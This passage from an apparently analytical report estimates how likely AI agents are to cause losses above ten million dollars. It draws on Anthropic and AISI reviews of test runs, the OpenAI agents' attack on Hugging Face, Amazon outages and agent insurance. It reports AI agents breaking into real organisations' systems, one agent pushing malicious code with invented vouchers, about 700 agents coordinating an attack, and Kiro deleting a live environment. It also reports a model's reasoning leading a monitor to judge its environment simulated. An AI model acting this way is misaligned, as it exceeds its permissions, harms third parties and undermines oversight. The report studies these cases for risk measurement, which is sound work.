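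Surveys can also miss incidents, because respondents cannot report what an agent did if nobody knew it was running. In the Cloud Security Alliance survey for Token Security, 68% of organisations were highly confident that they could see their agents, yet 82% had discovered unknown ones in the past year.

To estimate the chance of a large loss from the 10,500 incidents, we need to know how many were expensive, and the published percentages don't show this. If 1% cost at least $100,000, there would be 105 such losses. With a tail index of 1, about one of them would exceed $10 million, and the chance of at least one loss that large in a year would be 65%. If only 0.1% of incidents cost at least $100,000, the chance would be 10%. The forecast therefore depends heavily on this share, which we have assumed.

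A more useful survey would ask each firm for the gross cost of its most expensive agent loss in the past year, how many agents had production access, and whether the loss had become public. The answers would supply severity, exposure and d, respectively. A sample of a few hundred firms would probably still contain no ten-million-dollar loss, but it could show how many losses exceed $100,000, the count used in the tail rule.

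## Reviews of agent test runs: rates with a known denominator

In July and August 2026, two organisations published reviews of their own agent test runs. Unlike incident registers and surveys, these reviews give the total number of runs, so incident rates can be calculated. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, examined 141,006 runs and found six that reached the real systems of outside organisations, or about 4 in 100,000. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, found unsanctioned actions on the internet in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8 in 100. The second rate is about 1,900 times the first, and neither is a rate of financial losses.

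### What the two organisations counted

Anthropic began reviewing its cybersecurity test runs on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its own agents had broken into another company during a test. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes tests in which a model has to find data hidden in a fictional network. The model was told that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left access open. In six runs, Claude models entered the systems of three real organisations, one of which was affected in four of the runs. In the most serious case, the model reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed the intrusions, so without the review these cases would probably never have reached a public register.

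AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers one evaluation of seven models. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' classifiers, the filters that normally block cyberattacks. On 28 July a security alert showed unusual data leaving a test machine. AISI stopped the evaluation, reviewed all 122 runs and found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of them. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented people to vouch for it. A human maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

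### Exact intervals for rare events

A rate based on six cases is imprecise, however many runs there were. The usual method of adding and subtracting a margin of error works badly for small counts. For Anthropic's three incidents, it gives a range from −0.4 to 6.4, although a count can't be negative.

The exact, or Clopper–Pearson, interval avoids this problem. If each of n runs independently has a chance p of producing a case, the probability of exactly k cases is

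P(X = k) = C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. For an observed count x, the lower end of the 95% interval is the p at which x or more cases would occur only 2.5% of the time. The upper end is the p at which x or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time. With six cases, these ends correspond to 2.2 and 13.1 expected cases, which we then divide by 141,006.

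| Count (observed) | Rate per 100,000 runs | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: 6 runs of 141,006 | 4.3 | 1.6 to 9.3 |
| Anthropic: 3 incidents in the same runs | 2.1 | 0.4 to 6.2 |
| AISI: 10 runs of 122 | 8,200 | 4,000 to 14,600 |

The intervals for the two organisations are so far apart that chance alone is a very poor explanation for the gap.

### Why the rates differ so much

Much of the difference may come from definitions. Anthropic counted runs in which a model gained access to a real organisation's systems, while AISI also counted failed attempts. If none of AISI's ten runs met Anthropic's stricter definition, the exact interval for AISI would run from zero to 3%, which includes Anthropic's rate. However, one case is debatable because, according to AISI's technical report, which Willison (2026) describes, an agent briefly had access to an isolated test environment where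 a suspicious member of the public was examining its code. Counting that case as a success would raise the lower end of the interval to about 21 in 100,000, which is above Anthropic's rate.

The test conditions also differed. Every AISI agent had internet access, whereas Anthropic's 141,006 runs are those in which a model could have obtained it. If only 1,000 of those runs had an open connection (an assumed number), Anthropic's rate would be 0.6%. AISI's task was also hard, and faulty instructions in some runs led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed.

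AISI also tested a different mix of models. Across its 122 runs, Anthropic's Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 (21%), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35, and the other five models in none of 44. A model's rate also varies with the situation. When Anthropic later recreated the circumstances of one incident in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models.

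Selection probably raises AISI's figure. AISI reported on this evaluation because something had gone wrong in it, so the rate has the same hindsight problem as a reference class built around Knight Capital's missing cap. Anthropic's figure includes many tests in which nothing happened, but its first search missed a set of transcripts. In its later assessment, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident from that set, dating from January 2026, which brought the total to seven runs.

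Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and tests unrelated to cybersecurity, and found no other case as severe. Seven runs in 481 million is 1.5 in 100 million, about 2,900 times lower than the original rate. This change of denominator moves Anthropic's rate by more than the gap between its original rate and AISI's. Each rate is correct for its own set of runs, and a forecaster can apply it only to agents working under similar conditions.

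### Six runs are not six independent observations

The exact interval assumes that the runs are independent, but four of the six cases in Anthropic's runs came from the same evaluation. The fictional company in that evaluation had the same name as a real company's website, so every further run of it could lead the model to the same victim. Suppose that the runs were split equally among 100 evaluations. If the six cases were independent, the chance that four or more would fall in the same evaluation would be about one in 68,000.

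We can estimate how much information the six runs contain. If the incidents are independent but the runs within each are not, the effective number of observations is the square of the total number of runs divided by the sum of the squared incident sizes:

(4 + 1 + 1)² ÷ (4² + 1² + 1²) = 36 ÷ 18 = 2

Anthropic's six runs therefore give an estimate about as precise as two independent cases would. The equivalent number may be even lower, because the same outside partner built all the environments where the incidents happened, and a misconfiguration in each had left internet access open. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes the four incidents as a single problem in the evaluation supply chain, not four independent model failures. If that is right, more runs in the same environments would reveal little about how often such a misconfiguration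 occurs. A forecaster would need to know how many testing partners and environments there were, and how many had this kind of error.

AISI's ten runs are not independent either. AISI says the 19 actions "clustered into a few connected behaviours", and most came from one sustained effort by a single agent. Later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left online. Chaos Labs' *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script* reports that the GPT-5.6 Sol run also used an account from another run, so the rate of one in 35 may partly reflect what other agents had done. If the ten runs had only three independent starting points (again an assumption), the rate would be 2.5%, with an exact interval from 0.5% to 7%. The AI Incident Database's *AI Security Institute (United Kingdom)* lists all 19 actions as one incident.

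### Hugging Face: one event or 700?

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reviewed the agents' records for the evaluation organisation METR. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. About 1,200 of them communicated through an improvised message board, and about 700 joined the attack. The counts are approximate, partly because the investigators relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the records.

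The attack is one loss event under the definition used here, because the agents worked together against one victim. Counting agents would give 700, and counting actions could give more than 17,000, the number of recorded events in Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). If OpenAI launched 30,000 agents (an assumed number), 2.3% of them took part. That percentage describes how agents behaved in one episode. Estimating how often such episodes happen requires the number of comparable groups of agents that OpenAI and others have run, which is not public.

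The agents did not decide independently whether to join the attack. Of the 533 that had been on the message board for at least four hours beforehand, over 90% quickly joined. If each had joined independently with a probability of 2.3%, we would expect about 12 of the 533 to join.

Two mechanisms can produce a cluster like this. One is a common cause, such as a shared flaw that affects many agents. In OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from a set of 198 that none of the company's models had solved, so many agents were stuck for a similar reason. The other is contagion, in which one agent's action makes the next more likely. After one agent shared a way into Hugging Face's systems and another reproduced it, hundreds abandoned other work to join in. A company can remove a common cause by repairing the flaw,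 but contagion can spread to any agent that can communicate with the others. Past clusters may therefore be a poor guide to the size of the next one.

### What clusters do to the Poisson formula

The Poisson formula still works if clusters, rather than agents, arrive independently. Let ν (nu) be the expected number of clusters in a year and c the chance that a cluster includes a loss above the threshold. Then

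P = 1 − exp(−νc)

The effect of clustering depends on how losses arise within a cluster. Suppose there are ten clusters a year, each with 700 agents, and each agent has a one in 10,000 chance of causing a ten-million-dollar loss. The expected number of losses is 0.7, and a forecaster who treated all the agents as independent would calculate a 50% chance of at least one. The table compares that figure with the chance under three kinds of cluster, and all its inputs are assumptions.

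| Losses within a cluster | Chance per cluster (c) | Chance of at least one in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent causes a loss independently, with a chance of 1 in 10,000 | 6.8% | 49% |
| Either every agent causes a loss or none does, with a chance of 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| In one cluster in ten, each agent does $20,000 of damage to the same victim | 10% | 63% |

Clustering hardly matters in the first row but matters greatly in the second, because the 7,000 agents there amount to only ten separate chances of a loss. In the third row, no single agent comes close to the threshold, but 700 together cause a loss of $14 million. A forecaster who looked only at the damage one agent can do would miss this loss. The Hugging Face incident resembles the third row in that many agents attacked one victim, although nobody has published the cost per agent.

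### The cost, and whether a test counts as deployment

Neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face appears to have published its total loss. Wijk and colleagues estimate that their investigation used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI provided for free. A headline in Fortune (2026) puts the cost to OpenAI in the millions, but the article says the company may have moved computing power from its existing research budget instead of spending more. Jacobs reports in *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* that Hugging Face's chief executive asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power to develop defences. That is ten times the threshold, but the request doesn't measure the company's loss.

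Other costs are still uncertain. OpenAI delayed some of its most advanced training after the attack, which may have cost more than the investigation. A forecast would have to specify whether to count the cost of such a precaution. OpenAI could also face legal costs. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* on a suit that holds the company responsible for its agents' conduct. OpenAI says the suit is without merit.

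Even a verified loss above ten million dollars might not settle a forecast about deployed agents. If "deployed" means that an organisation relies on an agent to do its work, none of the agents in these three cases qualifies. About 95% of the agents in the Hugging Face attack used an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The others used GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available, but with its cyber classifiers turned off. These agents also lacked production access in the sense used here, because nobody had permitted them to change the systems they entered.

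The argument for counting tests is that the victim loses the same amount whether the agent was being tested or deployed. AISI warns that harm may come from capable agents in internal research as well as from public products. A forecast about any AI agent should therefore count losses from tests and include test runs in its exposure. For a forecast about deployed agents, it is better to exclude these cases and use them as evidence about what agents may do when safeguards are weak. The AI Incident Database lists AISI as the "deployer" in its entry, so a forecaster relying on that label would include the case by mistake.

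### From unauthorised actions to ten-million-dollar losses

To turn a test rate into a forecast, we need to know how many runs deployed agents will do and how often they will exceed their permissions in ordinary work with safeguards on. Anthropic's later checks suggest that safeguards would help. The cyber classifiers of one of its newer models would have blocked all three incidents in its first report, and a safeguard in its coding product would have blocked two of them. But a separate monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated. Three incidents are too few to reliably estimate how much safeguards would reduce the rate.

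We also need to know how many successful unauthorised actions lead to a large loss. Neither review gives losses in dollars, so for this final step the next table uses the tail rule from the bank records, with a tail index of 1.

| Step | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Runs a year by agents with production access (assumed) | 100 million | 1 billion |
| Unauthorised access per run in Anthropic's tests (observed) | 4.3 in 100,000 | 4.3 in 100,000 |
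| Rate in ordinary work, as a share of the test rate (assumed) | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 |
| Share of cases that cost at least $100,000 (assumed) | 1% | 10% |
| Share of those that cost at least $10 million (assumed) | 1% | 1% |
| Expected losses above $10 million | 0.0004 | 4.3 |
| Chance of at least one | 0.04% | 99% |

The same observed rate is compatible with both a negligible chance and near certainty. The high column implies about 4,300 cases of unauthorised access a year, of which more than 400 would cost at least $100,000. Almost none of these have become public, so either companies hide nearly all of them or the high column is wrong.

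A run is also a poor unit of exposure because runs vary widely in length. Each Claude run that reached real systems involved 10 to 34 hours of active work, while a customer-service agent may finish a refund in seconds. A rate per hour or per action would be easier to apply to other deployments, but neither organisation has published one.

Finally, these reviews checked whether agents went beyond what they were allowed to do, but an agent can cause a large loss without doing so. For example, an agent with permission to pay invoices could send money to the wrong accounts for months. Grigorev had approved the command that deleted his course platform. To measure these losses, firms would have to record every production run, including the successful ones, along with each error and the cost of fixing it.

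## Amazon's outages: what counts toward ten million dollars and what counts as caused by an agent

News reports linked AI tools to an outage at Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), in December 2025 and to several outages on its shopping site in March 2026. Amazon denies that AI caused any of them. The December outage has the clearest link to an agent but probably cost very little. The largest March outage may have cost more than ten million dollars, but there is almost no public evidence that an agent caused it.

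### The AWS outage of December 2025

Kiro is a coding agent that Amazon sells to AWS customers and uses internally. In February 2026 the Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that AWS engineers had let Kiro make changes to a live system in mid-December. According to GeekWire's summary, Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours.

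Amazon confirmed an outage but described it as extremely limited. It affected only Cost Explorer, a tool that shows customers what they spend on AWS, in one of 39 regions. The region was in mainland China, according to CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*. Amazon said that no customer had contacted it about the problem. The company called the interruption brief but did not say how long it lasted, so the reported 13 hours are unconfirmed.

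Amazon blames user error. Jacobs, in *Amazon says AWS AI tools were involved in two outages*, reports that the engineer involved had broader permissions than expected. Through a spokesperson, Amazon accepted that AI tools were involved but called this a coincidence. Its public reply does not address whether Kiro chose to delete the environment. Both explanations could hold, because an agent may have chosen a destructive fix that overly broad permissions then allowed, as at PocketOS.

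It is less clear whether anyone approved the deletion. AWS told CRN that Kiro asks for authorization by default, but Jacobs reports that Kiro made the changes without human intervention. If both are right, somebody had changed the default or given permission in advance.

The Financial Times also reported an earlier disruption involving Q Developer, Amazon's AI coding assistant. Amazon said the claim that a second event had affected AWS was entirely false, but later told GeekWire that the event did happen, in a part of Amazon outside AWS.

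### The shopping site in March 2026

On 5 March, Amazon's shopping site and app failed for about six hours. CNA's *Amazon says it fixed issue that led to website outage for thousands* reports that the trouble began at around 2 p.m. Eastern time and had mostly ended by 8:16 p.m. User reports on the tracking site Downdetector peaked at about 22,000, but this figure does not measure how many customers were affected. *Proceed with caution* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that people could not check out, see prices or open their accounts. Amazon confirmed that a software deployment had caused the outage.

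*Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) summarises a Financial Times report that this was one of four high-severity incidents on the site in a single week. The only order counts come from internal documents that Business Insider obtained and NDTV relayed. According to these documents, Amazon lost 6.3 million orders on 5 March because of a change that bypassed the formal documentation and approval process. An incident on 2 March showed customers the wrong delivery times, produced about 1.6 million errors and lost 120,000 orders. The documents name Q as part of the trigger on 2 March, but NDTV mentions no AI tool in connection with 5 March.

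Amazon replied that the incidents were unrelated, that none involved AI-written code, and that only one involved AI tools. In that incident, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon did not say when that incident happened. The 2 March incident fits best because the internal documents link Q to that day, but this is an inference. Amazon did not mention the order counts, so they remain unconfirmed.

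The Financial Times saw two versions of a document prepared for a meeting about the outages. The first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents going back to the third quarter of 2025, but somebody removed that reference before the meeting. Outsiders cannot tell whether the removal hid an embarrassing finding or corrected a mistaken one.

Amazon also denies that it introduced new approval rules for engineers who use AI tools. NDTV reports a 90-day "code safety reset" that requires two people to review each change to about 335 critical systems. Both statements could be true if the reset applies whether or not AI was used to write the code.

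### Pricing the outage of 5 March

The following estimate is hypothetical. Its order count is reported but unconfirmed, and every other input is an assumption.

| Step | Input | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Orders lost | 6.3 million (reported) | |
| Average value of an order | $50 (assumed) | $315 million of orders |
| Share placed later | 80% (assumed) | $63 million of orders never placed |
| Amazon's lost revenue | Full value of its own sales (40% of orders) plus 30% fees on sellers' orders (assumed) | $36.5 million |
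| Amazon's lost profit | 10% of the value of orders never placed (assumed) | $6.3 million |
| Staff time | 10,000 hours at $100 (assumed) | $1 million |
| Refunds and credits | 100,000 customers at $10 (assumed) | $1 million |
| Amazon's total loss | | $8.3 million |
| Sellers' lost profit | 10% of their 60% share of orders never placed (assumed) | $3.8 million |
| Sellers' wasted advertising | 1 million clicks at $1 (assumed) | $1 million |
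| Loss to Amazon and sellers | | $13.1 million |

Amazon's lost revenue is well above ten million dollars, but Amazon itself lost less than that because it didn't have to buy or deliver goods that nobody ordered. The sellers also lost less than ten million dollars, but the two losses together exceed it. A forecaster who accepts every number in the table could therefore score the same outage as a hit or a miss, depending on which loss they count.

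The result depends most on the share of orders that customers placed later. If that share was 70% instead of 80%, Amazon's own loss would be $11.5 million, above the $10 million threshold. The internal documents may also have used "lost" to mean orders that customers never placed at all. In that case, the estimate shouldn't subtract anything for later orders, and Amazon's loss would be $33.5 million. NDTV doesn't explain how Amazon calculated the number.

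Ordoro (2026), which makes software for online merchants, describes shoppers who kept clicking on ads and reaching product pages after orders had stopped. Merchants who pay per click would have paid for visitors who could not buy. If the ads ran on Amazon, the $1 million that sellers wasted was income for Amazon, so the combined loss falls to $12.1 million. Some shoppers probably bought from other retailers instead, which reduces the loss to the economy as a whole but not to Amazon or its sellers.

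The 2 March incident looks much smaller. If the average order was $50, the 120,000 lost orders were worth $6 million. Even their full value would reach $10 million only if the average order exceeded $83. Compensation could have cost more than the lost orders, since a $5 credit for each of the 1.6 million errors would total $8 million. But one customer may have seen several errors, and nobody has reported that Amazon paid such credits.

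The December outage was probably smaller still. Customers could not view their spending, but their computing and storage kept running. If staff time at $100 an hour were the only cost, it would take about 7,700 people working for the full 13 hours to reach ten million dollars. Counting all AWS revenue during the outage would greatly overstate the loss, because almost all of the business was unaffected. CRN reports AWS sales of $35.6 billion for the fourth quarter of 2025, or about $210 million per 13 hours.

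### Four tests of attribution

Attributing a loss to an agent means judging that the agent's action caused it, rather than a human decision or another fault. There are at least four tests for this. A loss meets the execution test if the agent itself carried out the change that led to it, and the authorship test if the agent wrote the code and a person then approved it. It meets the but-for test, which lawyers use in many kinds of case, if it would not have happened without the agent. It meets the main-cause test if the agent mattered more than any other cause.

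The table applies them on the assumption that the bad advice from the wiki led to the incident of 2 March.

| Test | AWS, December 2025 | Shopping site, 2 March | Shopping site, 5 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Execution | Yes, according to the Financial Times | No, an engineer acted on advice | No public evidence |
| Authorship | No public evidence | Amazon denies it | Amazon denies it |
| But-for | Probably yes | Possibly | Amazon denies any AI involvement |
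| Main cause | Amazon denies it | Amazon denies it | Amazon denies any AI involvement |

Execution is usually the easiest of the four to check, because server logs can record which account sent a command and often which program it was using. This test also fits the definition of an agent as a system that acts through tools. The tool behind the wiki advice, like the Air Canada chatbot, replied in text, and a person acted on the reply. An obvious gap in the test is that a loss would not count if an agent persuaded an engineer to do something disastrous.

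An authorship test, which counts an outage if an agent helped write the code that caused it, would include far more events, and the number would grow even if agents became no more dangerous. Jacobs reports that Amazon wants 80% of its developers to use AI-assisted coding at least weekly. Once agents help write most code, most outages that follow a code change will pass this test, and a forecast about agents will become a forecast about software in general. Human review also makes responsibility harder to assign, since the reviewer had a chance to catch the error.

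Amazon mainly argues that the December issue could also have occurred with any other developer tool or a manual action. That is true of almost any accident involving excessive permissions. The but-for test depends on whether the outage *would* have occurred if an engineer had done the job by hand, and an engineer asked to make a change would not normally delete the whole environment. The misconfigured role was also a but-for cause, because without it Kiro could not have deleted anything.

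With enough data, a forecaster could put a probability on the but-for test. Suppose that changes made by agents cause outages r times as often as the same changes made by people, where r is the multiplier used earlier to compare agents with older software. Out of every r outages that follow agents' changes, one would have happened anyway, so the share due to agents is

(r − 1) ÷ r

This share is 80% if r is 5, and it exceeds half only if r is above 2. Amazon could in principle calculate r from its own deployment records, but it has not published it. For 2 March, the comparison would be with an engineer who looked up the answer without AI and might have been misled by the same outdated wiki.

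The main-cause test is the least useful for a forecast. When an outage needed both an agent's decision and a misconfigured role, nobody can measure which mattered more, and people tend to choose the cause they think somebody should have prevented. They may also have a stake in the answer. Amazon sells Kiro, so it has a commercial reason to blame the role's permissions, although this doesn't make its account wrong.

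Incident registers can omit these disagreements. The OECD's *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026) lists the December event as an AI incident and calls Kiro's changes unauthorized, although the engineers had reportedly allowed Kiro to make them. The OECD's *AI-Assisted Code Changes Cause Major Outages at Amazon* (2026) attributes the March outages to poorly reviewed AI-generated code and lists AWS among the affected services. Amazon denies both claims.

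A forecaster who counted every event that the press linked to AI would count at least six agent-caused outages at Amazon: the one in December, the earlier one involving Q Developer, and four in March. Only one of these has public evidence that it passes the execution test, and by Amazon's account, none passes the main-cause test. Any base rate built on these events would vary as widely as these counts.

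A reasonable rule is to count a loss only if the agent carried out the change, with or without a person's approval, and the loss would probably not have occurred otherwise (the but-for test). This rule would include Grigorev's course platform, because his agent ran the command that he had approved. It would exclude advice and human-deployed code, which should be forecast separately. The uncertain date of the wiki incident also matters less under this rule. If the bad advice led to the outage of 5 March, the but-for test alone might count a loss above ten million dollars, but the combined rule would still exclude it.

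Some events will have no known cause when the forecast closes. On Black Friday, 27 November 2026, shoppers reported problems with Amazon's site and app. International Business Times' *Amazon Down On Black Friday* found no explanation from Amazon that morning. However large the loss, an event like this should not count unless evidence of an agent's role appears before the forecast closes.

### Defining the threshold

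"Ten million dollars" should mean US dollars of a stated year. For losses in another currency, such as those of customers in the Chinese region, the forecast can use the exchange rate on the day of the event. Inflation matters little within a single year but more when a forecaster compares agents with older cases. At an assumed 3% a year, $10 million in 2026 equals about $7.4 million in 2016.

The best measure of loss lies between gross and net. It should subtract delayed orders and restored data, but not insurance payouts, which move the cost to the insurer without reducing it. Banks treat recoveries more strictly in their books, but those books serve a different purpose.

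The loss should consist of lost profit and extra spending, including refunds, repairs and staff time. It should leave out the value of the orders, the assets in the system and any fall in the share price. If a company is worth $2 trillion, ten million dollars is 0.0005% of its market value, far less than its shares move on an ordinary day. A forecast based on market value could come true after almost any negative news story.

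Whether to count one firm's losses or everyone's depends on who will use the forecast. A company buying insurance may care only about its own. A forecast of how much damage agents can do should add up the losses of all affected firms and customers, including Amazon's sellers in the example above. Payments between them should cancel out. This total is harder to verify than one firm's accounts, but leaving out the sellers would omit more than a third of the estimated loss.

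All the losses in the total must come from one root cause, which should be a specific change or fault. Amazon calls the March incidents unrelated, so their costs should stay separate. A broader cause that the incidents might share, such as pressure to adopt AI tools quickly, should not count, because accepting it would let somebody add up a year of small losses and report them as one large loss.

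The forecast also has to specify whose loss estimates it will accept. A sensible ranking, from most to least preferred, is audited accounts or a regulator's findings, a court's findings, an insurer's assessment, the company's own figure, and an estimate from an independent firm that publishes its method. Order counts from leaked documents are useful evidence, but they measure activity rather than loss. Under this rule, the 5 March outage has no accepted estimate. Amazon may never publish one, because ten million dollars is less than a thousandth of the $12.5 billion in operating income that AWS alone earned in one quarter.

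Some accepted estimates will be ranges that include the $10 million threshold. For these, the forecast should use the estimator's own central figure if there is one, and otherwise the geometric mean, which is the square root of the product of the two ends. A true loss of half the estimate is usually about as plausible as one of twice the estimate, so the ordinary midpoint gives too much weight to the high end. If an insurer puts a loss between $4 million and $20 million, for example, the midpoint is $12 million, which would count, but the geometric mean is $8.9 million, which would not.

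### One, ten or a hundred million dollars

A threshold of $1 million or $100 million would produce quite different forecasts from one of $10 million. The next table assumes one qualifying loss a year above $10 million and a tail index of 1, the approximate value in the bank records. The last two columns use the hypothetical losses from 5 March to show whether an outage of that size would meet each threshold, ignoring whether an agent caused it.

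| Threshold | Expected losses in a year | Chance of at least one | Amazon's loss alone ($8.3 million) | With sellers ($13.1 million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 10 | over 99.9% | Counts | Counts |
| $10 million | 1 | 63% | Does not count | Counts |
| $100 million | 0.1 | 10% | Does not count | Does not count |

A $1 million threshold would be useful because losses of that size should be common enough to build up a record within a year or two, and one could close a small company. But if the assumed rate is roughly right, forecasting at least one such loss is too easy to show any skill. Many of these losses would also stay private. Some cases would still be hard to classify, since estimates for PocketOS range from $14,000 to $2.75 million.

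With a $100 million threshold, disputes over staff time or wasted advertising rarely affect whether a loss counts. Knight Capital's loss is well above the threshold, as are all the estimates for CrowdStrike's outage. A loss that large is also harder to conceal. But most years would probably not have one, so it could take a decade or more to learn whether a forecaster who says 10% is better than one who says 3%.

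Ten million dollars is a reasonable main threshold because the outcome is uncertain enough for a one-year forecast to be informative. However, it requires a more precise definition of which losses count and which were caused by an agent. Forecasters should also give probabilities for $1 million and $100 million, so readers can check whether the three probabilities are consistent with a plausible tail index.

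Combining these choices, a forecast for 2027 could read as follows:

> Between 1 January and 31 December 2027, an AI agent with production access will execute a change that causes a loss of at least $10 million in 2026 US dollars. The loss must probably not have occurred without the agent. It includes the lost profit and extra spending of everyone affected by that one change, up to 90 days after the event. Restored data and delayed sales are subtracted, but insurance payments are not. An accepted estimator must publish a figure for the loss by 30 June 2028.

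None of Amazon's outages would have met an equivalent definition written for the year in which it occurred. The December outage probably counts as caused by an agent, but the loss was almost certainly too small. The 2 March incident doesn't count as caused by an agent, because an engineer carried out the change, and its cost was probably below the threshold too. The 5 March outage may have been large enough, but there is no accepted estimate of its cost and no public evidence that an agent executed the change.

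## Insurance contracts for agent losses

An insurer that covers agent losses has to decide whether an agent caused a loss, which costs count, and how likely a large loss is. A forecaster faces the same questions but doesn't risk money on the answers. The forecaster can't read the probability of a large loss straight from the premium, the price of a policy, because insurers have almost no agent claims to base prices on and a policy often pays only part of a large loss.

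### From an incident to a payment

A policy's trigger describes the events the insurer has agreed to pay for. Existing cyber and software policies mostly cover breaches, outages and professional errors, according to *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* uses the PocketOS deletion, which involved no attacker, to show how unclear it can be which policy covers a loss caused by AI. A policy written for AI can have a broader trigger. For example, Armilla AI's *Affirmative AI Liability Insurance* describes one that applies when an AI application causes damage by failing to perform as intended.

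If the trigger applies, the policyholder bears an initial amount, the deductible D, and the insurer pays the rest up to the limit C. For a loss of size S,

payment = min(max(S − D, 0), C)

If D is $50 million, C is $200 million and no exclusion applies, the insurer pays $63.7 million on United Airlines' claimed CrowdStrike loss of $113.7 million.

The payment also depends on which losses count as one event. Suppose an agent's faulty instructions cause 20 losses of $300,000 each at a firm with a deductible of $1 million per event and a limit of $10 million. If the losses count as one event, the insurer pays $5 million. If they count as 20 events, the insurer pays nothing, because each loss is below the deductible. Trout and colleagues note that billions of dollars depended on whether the attacks on the Twin Towers were one event or two. They suggest that AI policies specify what connects separate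 losses into one event, such as errors from the same bad dataset.

Exclusions deny coverage for some losses that meet the policy's trigger, and applying them often requires proof of the cause. Trout and colleagues recommend excluding losses that begin with a failure at the model provider. To apply this exclusion, a claims adjuster must determine whether the error came from the model or from the client's own software. The adjuster may have to run the same prompts on the model without that software and check the client's data and instructions. Trout and colleagues consider the exclusion effectively unenforceable without detailed logs. Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* describes a likely dispute in which a business blames the developer and the developer replies that the business set up the agent wrongly.

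### What insurers cover and exclude

Most cover for agent errors is "silent", meaning that the policy doesn't mention AI but its general wording covers them. Trout and colleagues estimate that over 90% of insurers' exposure to agent risk was silent as of March 2026.

Insurers are now reducing silent cover. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk, writes standard wording that many insurers use. PropertyCasualty360 (2025) reports that ISO filed new exclusions for generative AI in many US states, with a proposed start date of 1 January 2026. The table uses the text of ISO's *Exclusion* (2025) for form CG 40 48 and ISO's *Exclusion* (2025) for form CG 35 08. Its description of the broadest form comes from Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*.

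| Form | Type of policy | Harm excluded if it arises out of generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (such as defamation) |
| CG 40 48 | General liability | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Products liability | Bodily injury and property damage |

ISO defines generative AI as a machine-based system that learns from data and can create content or responses, including code. An agent built on a language model would probably meet this definition, although the forms don't mention agents.

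The exclusions are optional, so a firm has to read its policy to know whether one applies. In July 2026, a lawyer quoted in Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* said that more insurers were asking state regulators for permission to use them. The broker Gallagher notes in *What construction companies should know* that the broadest form has begun to appear on policies. Three insurers, WR Berkley, Cincinnati Financial and Philadelphia Insurance, have filed AI exclusions of their own. According to Trout and colleagues, US regulators have approved over 80% of such forms.

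These forms may matter less for a ten-million-dollar agent loss than the publicity suggests. A deleted database or a series of wrong payments mostly causes lost income and repair expenses, which a firm would normally claim under a cyber policy. Its customers' financial losses would more often fall under technology errors-and-omissions insurance. But insurers are narrowing AI cover in those policies too. Fenwick's *The End of ‘Silent AI’?* warns that each type of policy is changing separately, which can leave losses that no single policy fully covers.

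Some insurers now explicitly cover losses caused by AI. Armilla, an agency that issues policies backed by insurers including Chaucer and Axis Capital (Armilla AI's *Protecting AI Pioneers*), offers up to $25 million per organisation. Its cover includes autonomous agents, according to FF News' *Armilla AI Raises Lloyd’s-Backed Coverage to $25M* (2026). *Chaucer, Armilla bet big on standalone AI coverage* (Araullo, 2026) describes a joint product with preset rules for dividing a loss between cyber, technology and AI cover. Trout and colleagues found no limit above $50 million, and describe these products as expensive and often narrow. A single policy of this kind can therefore cover a $10 million agent loss, but probably not a $100 million one.

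### Trace-economic underwriting

To set a price, an insurer needs to know how likely a claim is and how large it might be. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* proposes estimating both from the agent's trace, the log of its tool calls and messages. This method, called trace-economic underwriting, prices each episode separately. An episode consists of a customer, a task and the trace of the agent's work on that task. The customer matters because the same command can be harmless in a test system and very costly in a payments system.

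Fixed rules score each action on how hard it is to undo, how much it affects, how uncertain the agent was, when it happened, and how clearly the logs would show that it caused a loss. The score for how hard it is to undo multiplies the rest, so an action that only reads data scores zero. The rules then combine the scores, with extra weight on the most dangerous actions, and convert the result into p, the probability of a claim. The expected claimable loss is

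L = p × v × (1 − ρ) × E[min(max(S − D, 0), C)]

Here v is a discount between 0 and 1 that depends on how well the logs can prove the cause, and ρ (rho) is the share of the covered loss that the customer keeps. E[…] is the average payment over all possible loss sizes.

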